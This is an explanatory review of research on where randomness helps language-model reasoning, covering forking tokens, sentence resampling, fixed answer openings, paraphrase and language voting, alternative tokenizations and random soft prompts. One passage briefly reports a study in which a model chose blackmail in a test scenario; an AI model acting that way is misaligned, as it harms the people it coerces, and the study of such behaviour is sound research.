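In one example from *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), a model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five base-16 digits take four binary digits each, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. The share of continuations that ended in 19 fell steadily from the sixth sentence to the twelfth, then jumped after the 13th, in which the model proposed converting the number to decimal first.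 An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer at once, misses the effect of the 13th sentence because the model needed more than 20 further sentences to work out 19.

Comparing finished paths can also mislead in the opposite way. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (*Thought Branches*, 2025) had the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 decide whether to interview a job applicant. Paths that contained "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a no 99% of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect because the earlier text had already settled the decision. Resampling shows this by comparing the answers generated from just before the sentence with those generated from just after it.

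When a sentence is resampled, the model may write the same thing again, so Bogdan and colleagues counted only continuations whose first new sentence differed in meaning from the original. Macar and colleagues found that a deleted idea can also return several sentences later, so they kept resampling until it no longer came back. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that resampling takes a lot of compute and, because it regenerates everything after the cut, does not isolate one step's direct effect on another. Isolating direct effects matters less here, since the question is whether a random draw changes the final answer by any route.

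### Forking tokens

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for single tokens that change the outcome, which they call forking tokens. They used GPT-3.5 and about 30 questions from each of seven tasks. At every position on a path, they tried each alternative token with a probability of at least 5% and drew 30 continuations from it, which took about a million tokens per path. They then used a statistical model to detect sudden changes in the answers. They found at least one in 63% of the last-letter puzzles, 43% of the MMLU questions, 32% of the HotpotQA questions and 27% of the GSM8K problems, but in none of the coin-flip questions.

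One HotpotQA question depended on naming an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Until the 34th token, the most common answer among continuations was Robin Tunney, which was right. At that token the greedy path named Mia Sara, who was born on the same day in 1967, and almost all later continuations ended in the wrong answer. A vote over fresh samples would probably have given the right one. In a physics question, the model gave the token "9" a probability of 54% and "8" 29%. Greedy decoding chose the 9 and answered 9.8, but the right answer was 8.9.

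At some forks, no branch leads to the right answer. On one GSM8K problem, the leading answer was either $3,528 or $504, depending on whether the model opened a bracket at one point. The right answer was 21, so sampling at that point only changed which wrong answer was favored.

Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the probability that a model samples a whole answer without drawing a token that greatly changes the likely outcome. The average ranged from 13% on MMLU to 33% on AQuA. Such draws are rare at any one position, but at least one becomes likely over a long text.

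These estimates are noisy. If an answer's true share is 50%, a share measured from 30 continuations is typically off by about 9 percentage points. The researchers also weighted each continuation by its probability, so a few of the 30 may have determined most of the result. A follow-up, *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026), drew 200 continuations at each step for two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 multiple-choice questions, and 1,000 on two of the questions. With that many samples, the answer shares changed smoothly along most of the path and jumped only at a few forks, so much of the jumpiness at low sample counts was due to chance.

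Most tokens have little effect on whether the final answer is right, even where the model is unsure which to pick. In *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 500 math problems that a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved in two to six of eight attempts. On each reasoning path, they picked a point among the 5% where the next token was most uncertain, then drew 128 continuations from every token with a probability of at least 1%. On average, the best token led to a right answer 7.3 percentage points more often than the worst, and in a tenth of cases the gap exceeded 14.1 points.

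Chance probably inflates even that figure. If each of five tokens led to a right answer half the time, the measured gap between the best and the worst would still average about 10 points with 128 continuations per token. The noise is smaller when success rates are close to 0 or 100%, and some of the differences are real, since Yang and colleagues raised accuracy by choosing tokens with a predictor trained on those differences. But at a typical uncertain token, the choice has little effect on whether the answer is right.

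Uncertainty about the next token is also a poor guide to where reasoning paths separate. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) examines one long solution by a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, chosen as an illustration. Of the ten most uncertain points, six came after the model was already certain to reach the right answer, so the uncertainty concerned only wording. The paper's own method picked points only in the first 26% of the text, where the model was still setting up and repairing its calculation. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026), which also uses the model's confidence to decide where to branch, reports that 83% of its branch points on the 2024 AIME fell inside or just after a key reasoning step. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because key steps make up much of a mathematical solution.

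### Plans and calculations

Sentences are a more natural unit than tokens for studying what kind of choice matters. Bogdan and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek and ten MATH problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect reasoning path for each problem and sampled 100 continuations from every sentence. The paths averaged 144 sentences, so they sampled about 14,000 continuations per path.

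They measured a sentence's effect with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities:

D = Σ q(a) ln(q(a) / p(a)), summed over every answer a

Here p(a) is the share of continuations that end in answer a when the sentence is present, and q(a) is the share when a sentence with a different meaning replaces it. If there are only two answers, D is 0.19 when the sentence raises the right answer's share from 40% to 70%, and 0.0002 when the share rises from 40% to 41%.

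Sentences that set out a plan, or that expressed doubt and turned back, had the largest effects. Calculation sentences were the most common type, at about a third of the total, but had smaller effects, probably because the plan determines most of the calculation that follows. If so, randomness would be more useful when it changes the plan than when it changes the arithmetic. The choice of problems makes forks look more common than they are, though, because a different reasoning path can't change the outcome on a problem the model always or never solves.

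### Fixing the first two tokens

The first tokens of an answer can act as a choice of plan. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, noticed this in Olmo-3-7B, a base model, which has learned to continue text but has not been trained further to act as an assistant. They sampled 2,000 answers to the MATH-500 problems at temperature 0.6. The model usually began by adding a period to the end of the prompt, and its success rate varied widely with what it wrote next.

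| Opening | Share of sampled answers (%) | Right when the model chose it (%) | Right when the researchers supplied it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period and blank line | 29 | 71.6 | 76.6 |
| Period and single new line | 56 | 24.8 | 26.2 |
| Anything else | 15 | 45.6 | |

The fourth column shows that the blank line helps, because accuracy stayed high when the researchers wrote it in for every problem. The third column alone could not show this, since the model might use the blank line mostly on easy problems.

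They then searched for the best opening without using any correct answers:

1. Find the 20 most probable openings of one or two tokens, averaged over 100 training problems.
2. For each opening, sample 16 continuations on each of 30 training problems.
3. Calculate the entropy of the final answers to each problem, which is zero if all 16 agree.
4. Drop any opening that leaves many more answers missing than usual, and pick the one with the lowest average entropy.

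The winning opening was a period, a blank line and the word "Okay", which cut the average entropy from 1.46 bits to 0.44. The table shows single-sample accuracy for the model with and without this opening, and for a version trained by reinforcement learning.

| Test | No fixed opening (%) | Fixed opening (%) | Reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 |
| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 |
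| HumanEval (programming) | 50.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 24.7 | 36.5 | 41.6 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8 | 22.7 | 30.0 |

Two tokens matched or beat reinforcement learning on the three easier tests, but not on the AIME competition problems. The AIME figures are rough because there are only 30 problems a year, though the trained version led in both years.

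Wang and colleagues tested 500 two-token openings on MATH-500, and the best scored 78.4%, only 1.1 points above the one their method had picked. Longer answers do not explain the gain. The method's opening raised the average length from about 4,800 tokens to 6,700, but some other openings produced answers twice as long as that and scored worse than no opening at all. The advantage also held when they cut all answers off at the same length, from 1,000 tokens upward. An automatic prompt optimizer that, unlike their method, had access to correct answers produced "Let's analyze the problem carefully", which scored 67.0%.

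The strongest evidence comes from having each version of the model continue an opening written by the other. The base model got 77.7% right when it continued an opening by the reinforcement-learning version. The trained version got 43.7% right when it continued an opening by the base model, barely more than the base model's 41.7% alone. The position of "Okay" also matters. Accuracy was 69% to 71% with "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph, but 23% to 30% with it at the start of the third to sixth, below the 38% that the model scored without it.

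Starting a response with "okay" works because it makes the model continue in the style of reasoning examples from its training, not because of the word itself. "Okay" opens 83% of the artificially generated reasoning examples in one stage of Olmo's training data. When part of that stage was repeated with "chicken" in place of "okay" throughout, accuracy with a "Chicken" opening rose from 2.4% to 37.2%.

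### Random openings and chosen ones

These results show how randomness can help a single answer. With sampling, the chance of a right answer is the average of the chances after each possible token, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. For Olmo on MATH-500, that average is 0.29 × 71.6 + 0.56 × 24.8 + 0.15 × 45.6, or 41.5%. Greedy decoding always follows the most probable token, which for this model and prompt is typically the single new line, the worst of the three. Sampling produces the blank line, the best of the three, more than a quarter of the time, and inserting the blank line directly guarantees it.

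At least one of sixteen random attempts nearly always includes a blank line, since the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.71¹⁶, or 0.4%. That fits the small rise in pass@16 on MATH-500, from 94.0% to 95.4%, with the fixed opening. The model could already solve nearly all the problems in some of its attempts, and the opening mainly made it succeed more often. On the 2024 AIME, pass@16 rose from 51.9% to 56.6%, still well short of the trained version's 68.6%.

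Voting over random samples can match the benefit of a fixed opening, but it takes more tokens. Without the opening, Olmo needed a vote over nine samples, and 6.7 times as many tokens, to match the score of a single answer with it. Three other base models needed 4 to 18 samples and 3.6 to 12 times as many tokens. A good fixed choice for the first two tokens worked much better than sampling them, but it did not replace randomness entirely, because the models still sampled the rest of each answer at temperature 0.6.

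Random opening tokens did not reliably improve accuracy. Wang and colleagues tried five pairs of tokens picked at random from the whole vocabulary, and accuracy ranged from 27.0% to 42.3%, compared with 41.5% with no fixed opening. Putting one random token after the blank line gave 33.3% to 47.1%, so a bad second token could cancel the benefit of a good first one. Sampling from the model's own probabilities favors openings that the model can continue sensibly, while arbitrary changes do not. This difference matters for methods that add random numbers to the input vectors, because doing so alters the first tokens.

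Text that a person writes into a path can fail for a similar reason. When Macar and colleagues inserted sentences to discourage a model from blackmail in a test scenario, handwritten sentences changed its decision very little, while sentences the model itself had produced at that point changed it much more. The pattern did not carry over cleanly to MATH problems, where handwritten sentences changed the model's immediate plan 65% of the time and the model's own sentences 55%. An improbable opening can still work. "Okay" without the blank line ranked 542nd on average among possible first tokens, yet Olmo scored 74.9% when the researchers supplied it.

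### Where fixed openings stop helping

The gains depend heavily on the model. No tested opening helped Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 0.5% with a plain instruction and 2.0% with Olmo's opening. With worked examples in the prompt, it scored 18.7%, and the same opening lowered this to 15.3%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had extra training on mathematical text and already wrote out solutions, gained at most 2 to 3 points. An opening's effect also depends on the prompt. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the chosen opening raised accuracy from 19.3% to 50.6% with one prompt and made no difference with another.

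Fully trained assistants gain much less. The instruction-following version of Olmo-3-7B went from 92.1% to 93.7%, and its reasoning version from 96.5% to 96.4%. The Qwen3 assistants gained 6 to 7 points with reasoning mode off and nothing with it on. In reasoning mode, an opening chosen for the base models lowered the Qwen3 assistants' accuracy by 7 to 10 points and cut their answers to about a third of the usual length. The gains are small partly because a model that already scores 96% on MATH-500 has little room to improve.

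The search for an opening also relies on short answers that a program can compare, so it would not carry over directly to essays or open-ended advice, where 16 good answers could all differ. Openings chosen on mathematics raised Olmo's programming scores, but with one prompt they lowered the two Qwen3 base models' programming scores by about 4 points. Agreement can be misleading even on mathematics, because an opening that led the model to the same wrong answer every time would look ideal.

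Reasoning models may still be sensitive to how an answer begins. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that small changes to the first tokens switch such models between working straight through a problem and going back to check, with large differences in accuracy on GSM8K, MATH-500 and the AIME. It proposes varying the opening on purpose, so that the samples include both styles and together solve a wider range of problems. This falls between drawing every token at random and fixing one opening for every problem. It suits pass@N better than a vote, which would count the answers from both styles alike.

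Evidence that late randomness does harm is weaker. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) cut a Llama model's answers to MMLU questions at the 25th or the 200th token and sampled new endings, and accuracy dropped substantially in both cases. The paper concludes that the model was committed to a path and could not safely leave it. But if the new endings are sampled the same way as the originals, average accuracy cannot change, because both sets of answers come from the same distribution. The drop suggests that the two sets differed in some other way, such as the temperature or how the researchers selected the original answers.

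## Experiments that vary the wording or encoding of the question

A vote over samples from one prompt converges on the model's most probable answer, even if that answer is wrong. Changing the prompt changes the probabilities of the answers and can make a different answer the most probable. Researchers have tried rewording the question, reordering the worked examples before it, translating it, and splitting the same text into different tokens.

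*Paraphrase and Solve* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from GPT-3.5. Jenna has 4 roommates, the electricity bill is $100 a month, and the question asks how much each roommate pays per year. Five people share the bill, so the answer is $240. Of the sampled reasoning paths, 15% reached that answer and 80% answered $300, which comes from dividing by four. When the question said that Jenna shares an apartment with 4 other people, 95% of the paths were right.

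Rewording can also lower the success rate, which fell from 80% to 5% on a problem about cupcakes. Across GSM8K, a single paraphrase raised a problem's success rate by more than 25 percentage points in 11.7% of cases and lowered it by more than 25 points in 13%.

### Voting over paraphrases

Zhou and colleagues had the model write several paraphrases of each problem, divided 40 sampled paths equally among them, and took a vote over all 40. The total stayed at 40 however many paraphrases there were, so the comparison separates variety from the number of votes. These are GPT-3.5's scores in percent:

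| Wordings that share the 40 paths | GSM8K | AQuA | MATH | MMLU mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 76.3 | 66.9 | 59.0 | 52.8 |
| One paraphrase | 72.2 | 63.4 | 55.0 | 48.4 |
| Two paraphrases | 76.0 | 65.8 | 56.5 | 52.8 |
| Four paraphrases | 77.7 | 67.3 | 57.5 | 56.0 |
| Eight paraphrases | 79.3 | 68.1 | 59.5 | 55.6 |

A single paraphrase scored about 4 percentage points lower than the original wording on every test, but eight paraphrases together scored 0.5 to 3 points higher. The gain therefore came from varying the wording rather than improving it. It is small, since 3 points on a sample of 300 problems is nine problems, and writing the paraphrases takes some extra tokens. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 0.9 or 1 gave no such gain on the tested subsets of AQuA and MMLU.

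All of the improvement on GSM8K came from problems that the original wording made hard. On the 31% of problems where at most half of the original paths were right, the vote's accuracy rose from 24.5% to 39.4%. On the rest, the original vote was almost always right, and the published scores imply that eight paraphrases lowered accuracy to about 97.5%.

Mixing good and bad wordings works because the bad ones usually scatter the answers. On one problem, 5% of the paths from the original wording were right and 20% gave the most common wrong answer, while every path from a paraphrase was right. With 20 paths from each wording, the right answer would get about 21 votes and the most common wrong answer about 4. Paraphrases that lowered the success rate spread the answers out far more often than they concentrated them on one wrong answer.

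Better paraphrases helped too. The researchers showed the model eight examples of rewordings that had raised the success rate on other problems. With these examples, the model scored 77.9% on GSM8K using one paraphrase and 80.2% using eight, so part of this larger gain came from better wording. Finding the examples requires problems with known answers. LLaMA-2-70B on MATH was a special case. A single ordinary paraphrase raised its score from 10.5% to 24.6%, so most of its gain did not come from variety.

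*Self-Para-Consistency* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used no random sampling. GPT-3.5 wrote two paraphrases of each question, then solved all three versions by writing a short Python program for each with greedy decoding. The final answer was the most common of the three. Because paraphrases sometimes lost a fact, the prompt for each one also included the original question.

| Method | GSM8K | SVAMP | ASDiv | GSM-Hard | Dates |
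|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One program | 76.8 | 82.5 | 85.8 | 56.8 | 77.2 |
| Vote over 5 samples, temperature 0.7 | 82.0 | 86.3 | 87.2 | 59.8 | 78.0 |
| Vote over 10 samples, temperature 0.7 | 83.4 | 86.8 | 88.4 | 60.6 | 77.8 |
| Vote over 3 wordings, greedy | 83.8 | 88.0 | 87.8 | 66.3 | 79.0 |

Chen and colleagues did not test ordinary self-consistency with three samples, so the two methods cannot be compared at equal numbers. Even with ten votes against three, self-consistency scored lower on four of the five tests. Generating the paraphrases takes one more call to the model, but the total is still below five. It is less clear why three wordings did so well. Chen and colleagues do not report how accurate a single answer to a paraphrase was, and a prompt that states the question twice might help by itself.

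### Example order, phrasing and language

*Multidimensional Consistency Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Lai, Zhang and Nissim, 2025) compared three kinds of variation in 12 open-weight models. The researchers used greedy decoding, so all the variety came from the prompt. They tried eight orderings of the four worked examples and five phrasings of the question, which were the original and four prompts built around the model's own rewrite of it. They also posed the same question in different languages, using MGSM, which has 250 GSM8K problems in 11 languages, and MATH500, which they machine-translated.

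The language vote used eight of the 11 languages. It left out Bengali, Swahili and Telugu because of their low scores on the same test, and this choice slightly favors the method. The table shows how many percentage points higher each vote scored than a single answer to the original English question, averaged over the models of each size.

| Test and model size | Order (8 paths) | Phrasing (5 paths) | Language (8 paths) | All (19 paths) |
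|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM, 7–8 billion parameters | 0.9 | 3.4 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| MGSM, 14–32 billion | 1.2 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| MGSM, 70–72 billion | 1.6 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| MATH500, 7–8 billion | 3.5 | 6.2 | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| MATH500, 14–32 billion | 5.1 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 10.4 |
| MATH500, 70–72 billion | 9.3 | 6.2 | 8.9 | 13.3 |

On the full GSM8K test, voting over the answers to different phrasings of each question raised accuracy by 3.8 points for the smallest models and 1.3 points for the largest, which already scored about 94%.

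One prompt, which told the model to rewrite the question and solve it in the same response, achieved more than half of the gain from phrasing without a vote. Averaged over the 12 models, it raised scores over the original question by 1.6 points on GSM8K and 3.7 on MATH500, while the full vote raised them by 2.9 and 6.4. But when the models saw only their own rewrite, all 12 did worse on GSM8K, by 1 to 6 points, partly because the rewrite lost information. When they saw the rewrite beside the original, as in Chen and colleagues' method, they scored about the same as with the original alone. Chen and colleagues' gains therefore more likely came from varying the wording than from rewriting itself, although they used a different model.

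The gain from voting across languages came from variety in the answers, since no model did much better in another language than in English. Mistral-22B scored about 43% on MATH500 in each of English, German, Spanish and Russian, and 53.8% when the answers were combined by vote. But more variety did not always bring a larger gain. Answers agreed most when the order of the examples changed (over 90% in every model) and least when the language changed, yet on MGSM, varying the phrasing helped more than varying the language. Answers in the languages the models handled less well differed from the English ones partly because they were wrong more often.

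The large gains of the biggest models on MATH500 are probably inflated. Qwen2.5-72B scored 63.2% with the standard prompt, no better than the 7-billion-parameter version, so the prompt probably lowered its score. Voting over example orders, voting over languages, and rewriting before solving each brought it to 74% or 75%. Bad variants can also make a vote less accurate. Two of the five phrasings tested on this model scored 23.8% and 22.0% on MATH500, and the vote over all five scored 67.0%, compared with 74.0% for the best phrasing alone.

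All these gains compare several answers with one, so part of them is what any vote would give. In one comparison, Lai and colleagues tested a vote over languages against ordinary self-consistency in English, with equal numbers of paths. The language vote was slightly worse for Llama 3.1 and better for Qwen2.5 from 16 paths upward. *Cross-Lingual Consistency* (2025) reports a clearer advantage for Gemma2-9B on MGSM, with 90.8% from one path in each of 11 languages and 88.0% from ten English paths, a difference of seven problems out of 250. Adding some of the languages lowered the score. Equal numbers of paths also do not mean equal computation. The same text takes so many tokens in Telugu that Lai and colleagues had to cut the worked examples from four to two.

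An older experiment gives a fairer comparison for example order. *Rationale-Augmented Ensembles in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) tested PaLM on GSM8K and took a vote over 40 outputs in every condition except the one that used a single greedy answer.

| Worked examples | Decoding | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Greedy, one answer | 56.5 |
| Shuffled each time | Greedy | 59.6 |
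| Fixed | Sampled (self-consistency) | 74.4 |
| Shuffled each time | Sampled | 75.4 |

Once the model was sampling its answers, shuffling the examples added only 1 point, and the pattern was similar on most of the other tasks. One exception was a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored 55.6% on this test with self-consistency. Replacing all the handwritten explanations in the examples with ones that the model had generated raised its score to about 68%. The handwritten explanations had probably lowered the score, because GPT-3 scored 65.5% with no explanations.

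### Splitting the same text into different tokens

Paraphrasing or translating a question can change its meaning. A more controlled method keeps every character the same and changes only how the text is divided into tokens. A program called a tokenizer divides the text using a fixed vocabulary of words and fragments. It normally returns one standard split, but others are usually possible. For example, if the vocabulary contains "token", "to" and "ken", the word "token" can enter the model as one piece or two, and the model receives different input vectors in each case.

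Sathe, Aggarwal and Sitaram (2025), in *Improving Consistency in LLM Inference using Probabilistic Tokenization*, voted over such splits:

1. Run the standard tokenizer on about 10 billion tokens of web text and count how often each token occurs. Its share of the total is its probability.
2. Score each possible split of the prompt by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.
3. Draw 64 splits at random, with higher-scoring splits more likely.
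4. Decode one answer greedily from each split and return the most common.

Suppose "token" has a probability of 1 in 10,000, "to" 1 in 100 and "ken" 1 in 100,000. The two-piece split then scores 1 in 10 million, a thousand times less than the single piece. Raising the scores to a power below one makes rare splits more likely, much as a higher temperature does for rare tokens.

The researchers compared this with a vote over 64 sampled chains of thought from the standard split. The table converts their relative gains into accuracy in percent. The single answer used no chain of thought.

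| Model | GSM8K, one answer | GSM8K, vote over samples | GSM8K, vote over splits | MATH, one answer | MATH, vote over samples | MATH, vote over splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 25.7 | 28.9 | 29.1 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2B | 5.9 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 7.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 25.4 | 30.5 | 28.6 | 10.9 | 13.0 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.7 | 45.5 | 42.9 | 13.0 | 16.7 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 55.6 | 66.2 | 67.3 | 18.2 | 21.2 | 21.4 |
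| Mistral-7B | 29.7 | 35.6 | 35.7 | 9.4 | 13.7 | 11.2 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 3.1 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 3.7 |

On average over these two tests and two others, AQuA and the common-sense test PIQA, voting over splits raised accuracy by 17.1% relative to a single answer, and voting over samples raised it by 16.4%. Splits led only because the average includes Mamba, which has a different architecture from the other models and did worse than its single answer on two tests when it sampled. Without Mamba, the averages are 17.5% for splits and 20.2% for samples.

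The comparison also put sampling at a disadvantage. The number of paths was equal, but the sampled paths used a temperature of 0.2, and Du and colleagues found that such low temperatures reduce a vote's accuracy on MATH by several points. Small differences in these results are not very reliable in any case. For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, the published gain from voting over samples (20.53%) is larger than the gain from counting a question as solved if any of the 64 samples was right (20.03%), which is impossible.

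On four multiple-choice tests, the models wrote no reasoning, and the option they gave the highest probability was taken as their answer. A vote over eight splits raised accuracy in 27 of 28 pairings of model and test. The exception was Mamba on the science questions of ARC, where accuracy fell from 35.6% to 32.0%. The gain came from the vote, since taking the most probable option across all eight splits slightly lowered accuracy in nearly every pairing. Unusual splits do not seem to improve single answers. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) found that random splits reduced accuracy surprisingly little, but that models treat the text as if it contained misspellings.

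### Different logic or only different wording?

Sathe and colleagues attribute their method's success to paths that differ in logic, whereas they say sampled paths often differ only in wording. Their evidence is their own reading of the outputs and one printed example. In it, a woman bought ten boards at $10 and five at $16, prices have risen by 50%, and the model must find her profit if she sells them all. Both sampled paths stopped at the sales total of $270 without subtracting the cost of $180. Both paths from unusual splits reached $90, one by raising the total cost by half and the other by repricing each kind of board. Those two paths do differ in method, but it's impossible to tell from one example how often this happens, and sampled paths would be expected to be nearly identical at a temperature of 0.2.

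Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, measured the difference on HumanEval programming tasks with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. They converted each program into a tree of its operations, ignoring variable names and specific values, and counted the small subtrees that two programs shared. To get the distance between the programs, they doubled this count, divided it by the total number of subtrees in both programs, and subtracted the result from one. Two programs with ten subtrees each and six in common are 0.4 apart.

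Unusual splits produced programs with different structures, even with greedy decoding. On most tasks, these programs varied more than programs sampled at temperature 1 when all outputs were counted. Among correct programs, the two methods gave about the same variety, and a program from one method differed from the other method's programs about as much as from its own method's. This supports what Sathe and colleagues claim about their own method but not what they claim about sampling, which also gave structurally different solutions once the temperature was high enough. The result may not fully carry over from programs to arithmetic reasoning.

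The methods differed in success even when they produced equal variety. On HumanEval, temperature sampling had a higher pass@N than unusual splits at every number of samples, and adding typos to the prompt fell between the two. Unusual splits also lengthen the prompt, and they came last again when Jain and colleagues compared the methods at the same number of prompt tokens. However, they solved a few tasks that temperature sampling never solved, so they may be worth adding to a pool of samples when software tests can identify a working program.

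## Experiments that add random noise inside the model

Noise injection randomly alters numbers inside the model, whereas rewording a question or splitting its text unusually only changes which tokens the model reads. Unlike a higher temperature, noise injection can change which token ranks first, which gives it another way to make a right answer more common. It could also lead the model into text that it continues badly, as arbitrary opening tokens sometimes did with Olmo. Most noise-injection methods also pick the best results or take a vote, and those steps can raise accuracy on their own.

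### Random vectors after the question

A model looks up each token's input vector in a table with one row per vocabulary token. A programmer can also insert vectors that match no row. Several research groups have trained such vectors, called soft prompts, to improve reasoning. In *From Noise to Diversity* (2026), researchers at the Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology and Seoul National University asked how much of the benefit comes from the training. They tried vectors with no training at all, which they call random soft prompts:

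1. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of all the numbers in the model's table of input vectors.
2. Fill 10, 15 or 20 new vectors with random numbers from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with that mean and standard deviation.
3. Insert them right after the question, before the marker that ends the user's turn.
4. Draw new vectors for every reasoning path.

In one test, researchers replaced the trained vectors in three methods with random ones. On MATH-500, the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model went from 72.3% to 75.1% with the first method, from 74.1% to 73.8% with the second and from 72.9% to 73.7% with the third. With the 7-billion-parameter version, random vectors scored 1.1 to 1.5 points lower than trained ones for two methods and the same for the third. Training one method's vectors at a thousand times the usual learning rate cut the smaller model's accuracy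 to 4.2%, so the vectors do affect its output.

Training therefore added little. But the smaller model scored 73.0% with no extra vectors, so the trained vectors barely helped, and matching their score shows little.

### Why the effect fades

At each step, a model's attention mechanism scores every earlier token, turns the scores into weights with softmax, as the decoder does when it picks a token, and uses the weights to average information from those tokens. Suppose the text so far contains n real tokens and L random vectors. Let S be the sum of the exponentials of the real tokens' scores, and R the same sum for the random vectors. The random vectors' share of the attention is then w = R / (S + R).

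Now let g be the logarithm of the ratio between the average real exponential, S/n, and the average random one, R/L. Then S = n · e^g · R/L, and substituting this into the formula for w gives

w = L / (L + n · e^g)

With 20 random vectors, 100 real tokens and g = 0, the random vectors get 17% of the attention. After the model has written 500 more tokens, their share falls to 3%, or to about 0.4% if g has also risen to 2.

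The formula only restates how attention works, so whether the noise fades depends on how g behaves. The researchers measured it in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Over the course of an answer, the average g rose from 2.6 to 6.7 in the first fifth of the model's layers and from 4.3 to 9.8 in the last fifth. It changed little overall in the middle layers, where the noise fades mainly because the number of real tokens grows. The vectors also had a larger effect on the model's uncertainty early in the answer. In the smaller model, they raised the average entropy of the next token from 0.133 to 0.194 over the first 5% of the answer, but only from 0.087 to 0.105 over the whole answer.

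### Random vectors compared with high temperature

The researchers compared the vectors' effect on the first token with that of a higher temperature. They measured the size of each change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for completely different ones. They used the 1.5-billion-parameter model and measured the accuracy of single paths on MATH-500.

| Compared with the same model at temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 3 | Random vectors, temperature 1 |
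|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the token rankings | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Probability of tokens outside the original top ten (%) | 5.2 | 29.1 | 21.9 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.060 | 0.218 | 0.131 |
| Accuracy (%) | 20.8 | 1.4 | 73.3 |

The random vectors changed the first token's probabilities more than temperature 2 did but less than temperature 3 did, and they also changed the tokens' ranking. Accuracy with the vectors was about 73%, while temperature 3 cut it to about 1%. The model scored 73.9% at temperature 1 without the vectors, so the vectors did not improve single paths on this test.

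The comparison puts temperature at a disadvantage. It matches the two methods on the first token, but the higher temperature applies to every token, while the vectors lose influence as the answer grows. The researchers also tried starting at a temperature of 2 to 3 and cooling to 1, but they spread the cooling over the length of an average answer, which is 547 tokens on MATH-500. Raising the temperature for only the first few tokens would be a closer match.

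### More problems solved in 16 tries

The strongest results come from drawing 16 paths per problem and checking whether any is right. These are pass@16 figures in percent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Setting | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 91.8 | 20.0 |
| Temperature 1.2 | 91.6 | 23.3 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 90.4 | 23.3 |
| Temperature 2 | 68.4 | 6.7 |
| Cooling steadily from 2 to 1 | 73.6 | 0.0 |
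| Best trained vectors on AIME (SoftCoT), temperature 1 | 91.4 | 30.0 |
| New random vectors for each path, temperature 1 | 92.8 | 36.7 |

On the AIME, adding the random vectors raised the number of problems solved from 6 to 11 out of 30, including all six that plain sampling solved. If the vectors made no difference, the five problems that only one method solved would all go to the same method about one time in 16, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive.

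Variety between paths may not explain all of the gain either. When the researchers drew one set of random vectors and used it for all 16 paths, the model solved 30.0% of the AIME problems, which accounts for three of the five extra problems. A shared set adds no variety between the paths because it changes the probabilities for all of them in the same way, as rewording the question would.

One of the five extra problems shows how the vectors can help. It describes a list of positive integers that add up to 30, whose only mode is 9 and whose median is a whole number not in the list. The list must have an even number of items, because the median of an odd-length list is always one of its items. Without the vectors, 3 of 16 paths considered an even-length list and none reached the right answer. With them, 6 considered an even-length list and 3 reached the right answer, although 2 of those 3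 contained faulty reasoning. This fits the earlier evidence that plans matter more than calculations at the points where paths separate.

Voting among the 16 paths would gain much less than pass@16 suggests. On the list problem, the right answer and a wrong one tied for first place with three votes each. On another of the five, a geometry problem, the right answer appeared in one of the 16 paths, which gave 11 different answers. The researchers rely mainly on pass@N as evidence, rather than voted accuracy.

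### Where random vectors did little or did harm

The researchers also measured single answers with greedy decoding, so that the vectors were the only source of randomness. The largest gains were on programming tests, where two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved by 2.1 to 6.2 percentage points. Most scores changed by less than one percentage point on tests with short multiple-choice answers, such as MMLU and PIQA, which leave little room for a change of plan.

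The placement of the vectors mattered a good deal. Putting them before the whole prompt lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K from 85.8% to 76.3%. Putting them at the end of a plain-text prompt, directly before the model's first token, lowered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model's score from 84.2% to 54.1%. The number of vectors also had an effect. With 128 of them, the smaller Qwen model scored 71.1% on MATH-500, compared with 73.0% without any. For the main mathematics results, the researchers chose the best of three lengths for each model and test, which makes small gains look larger.

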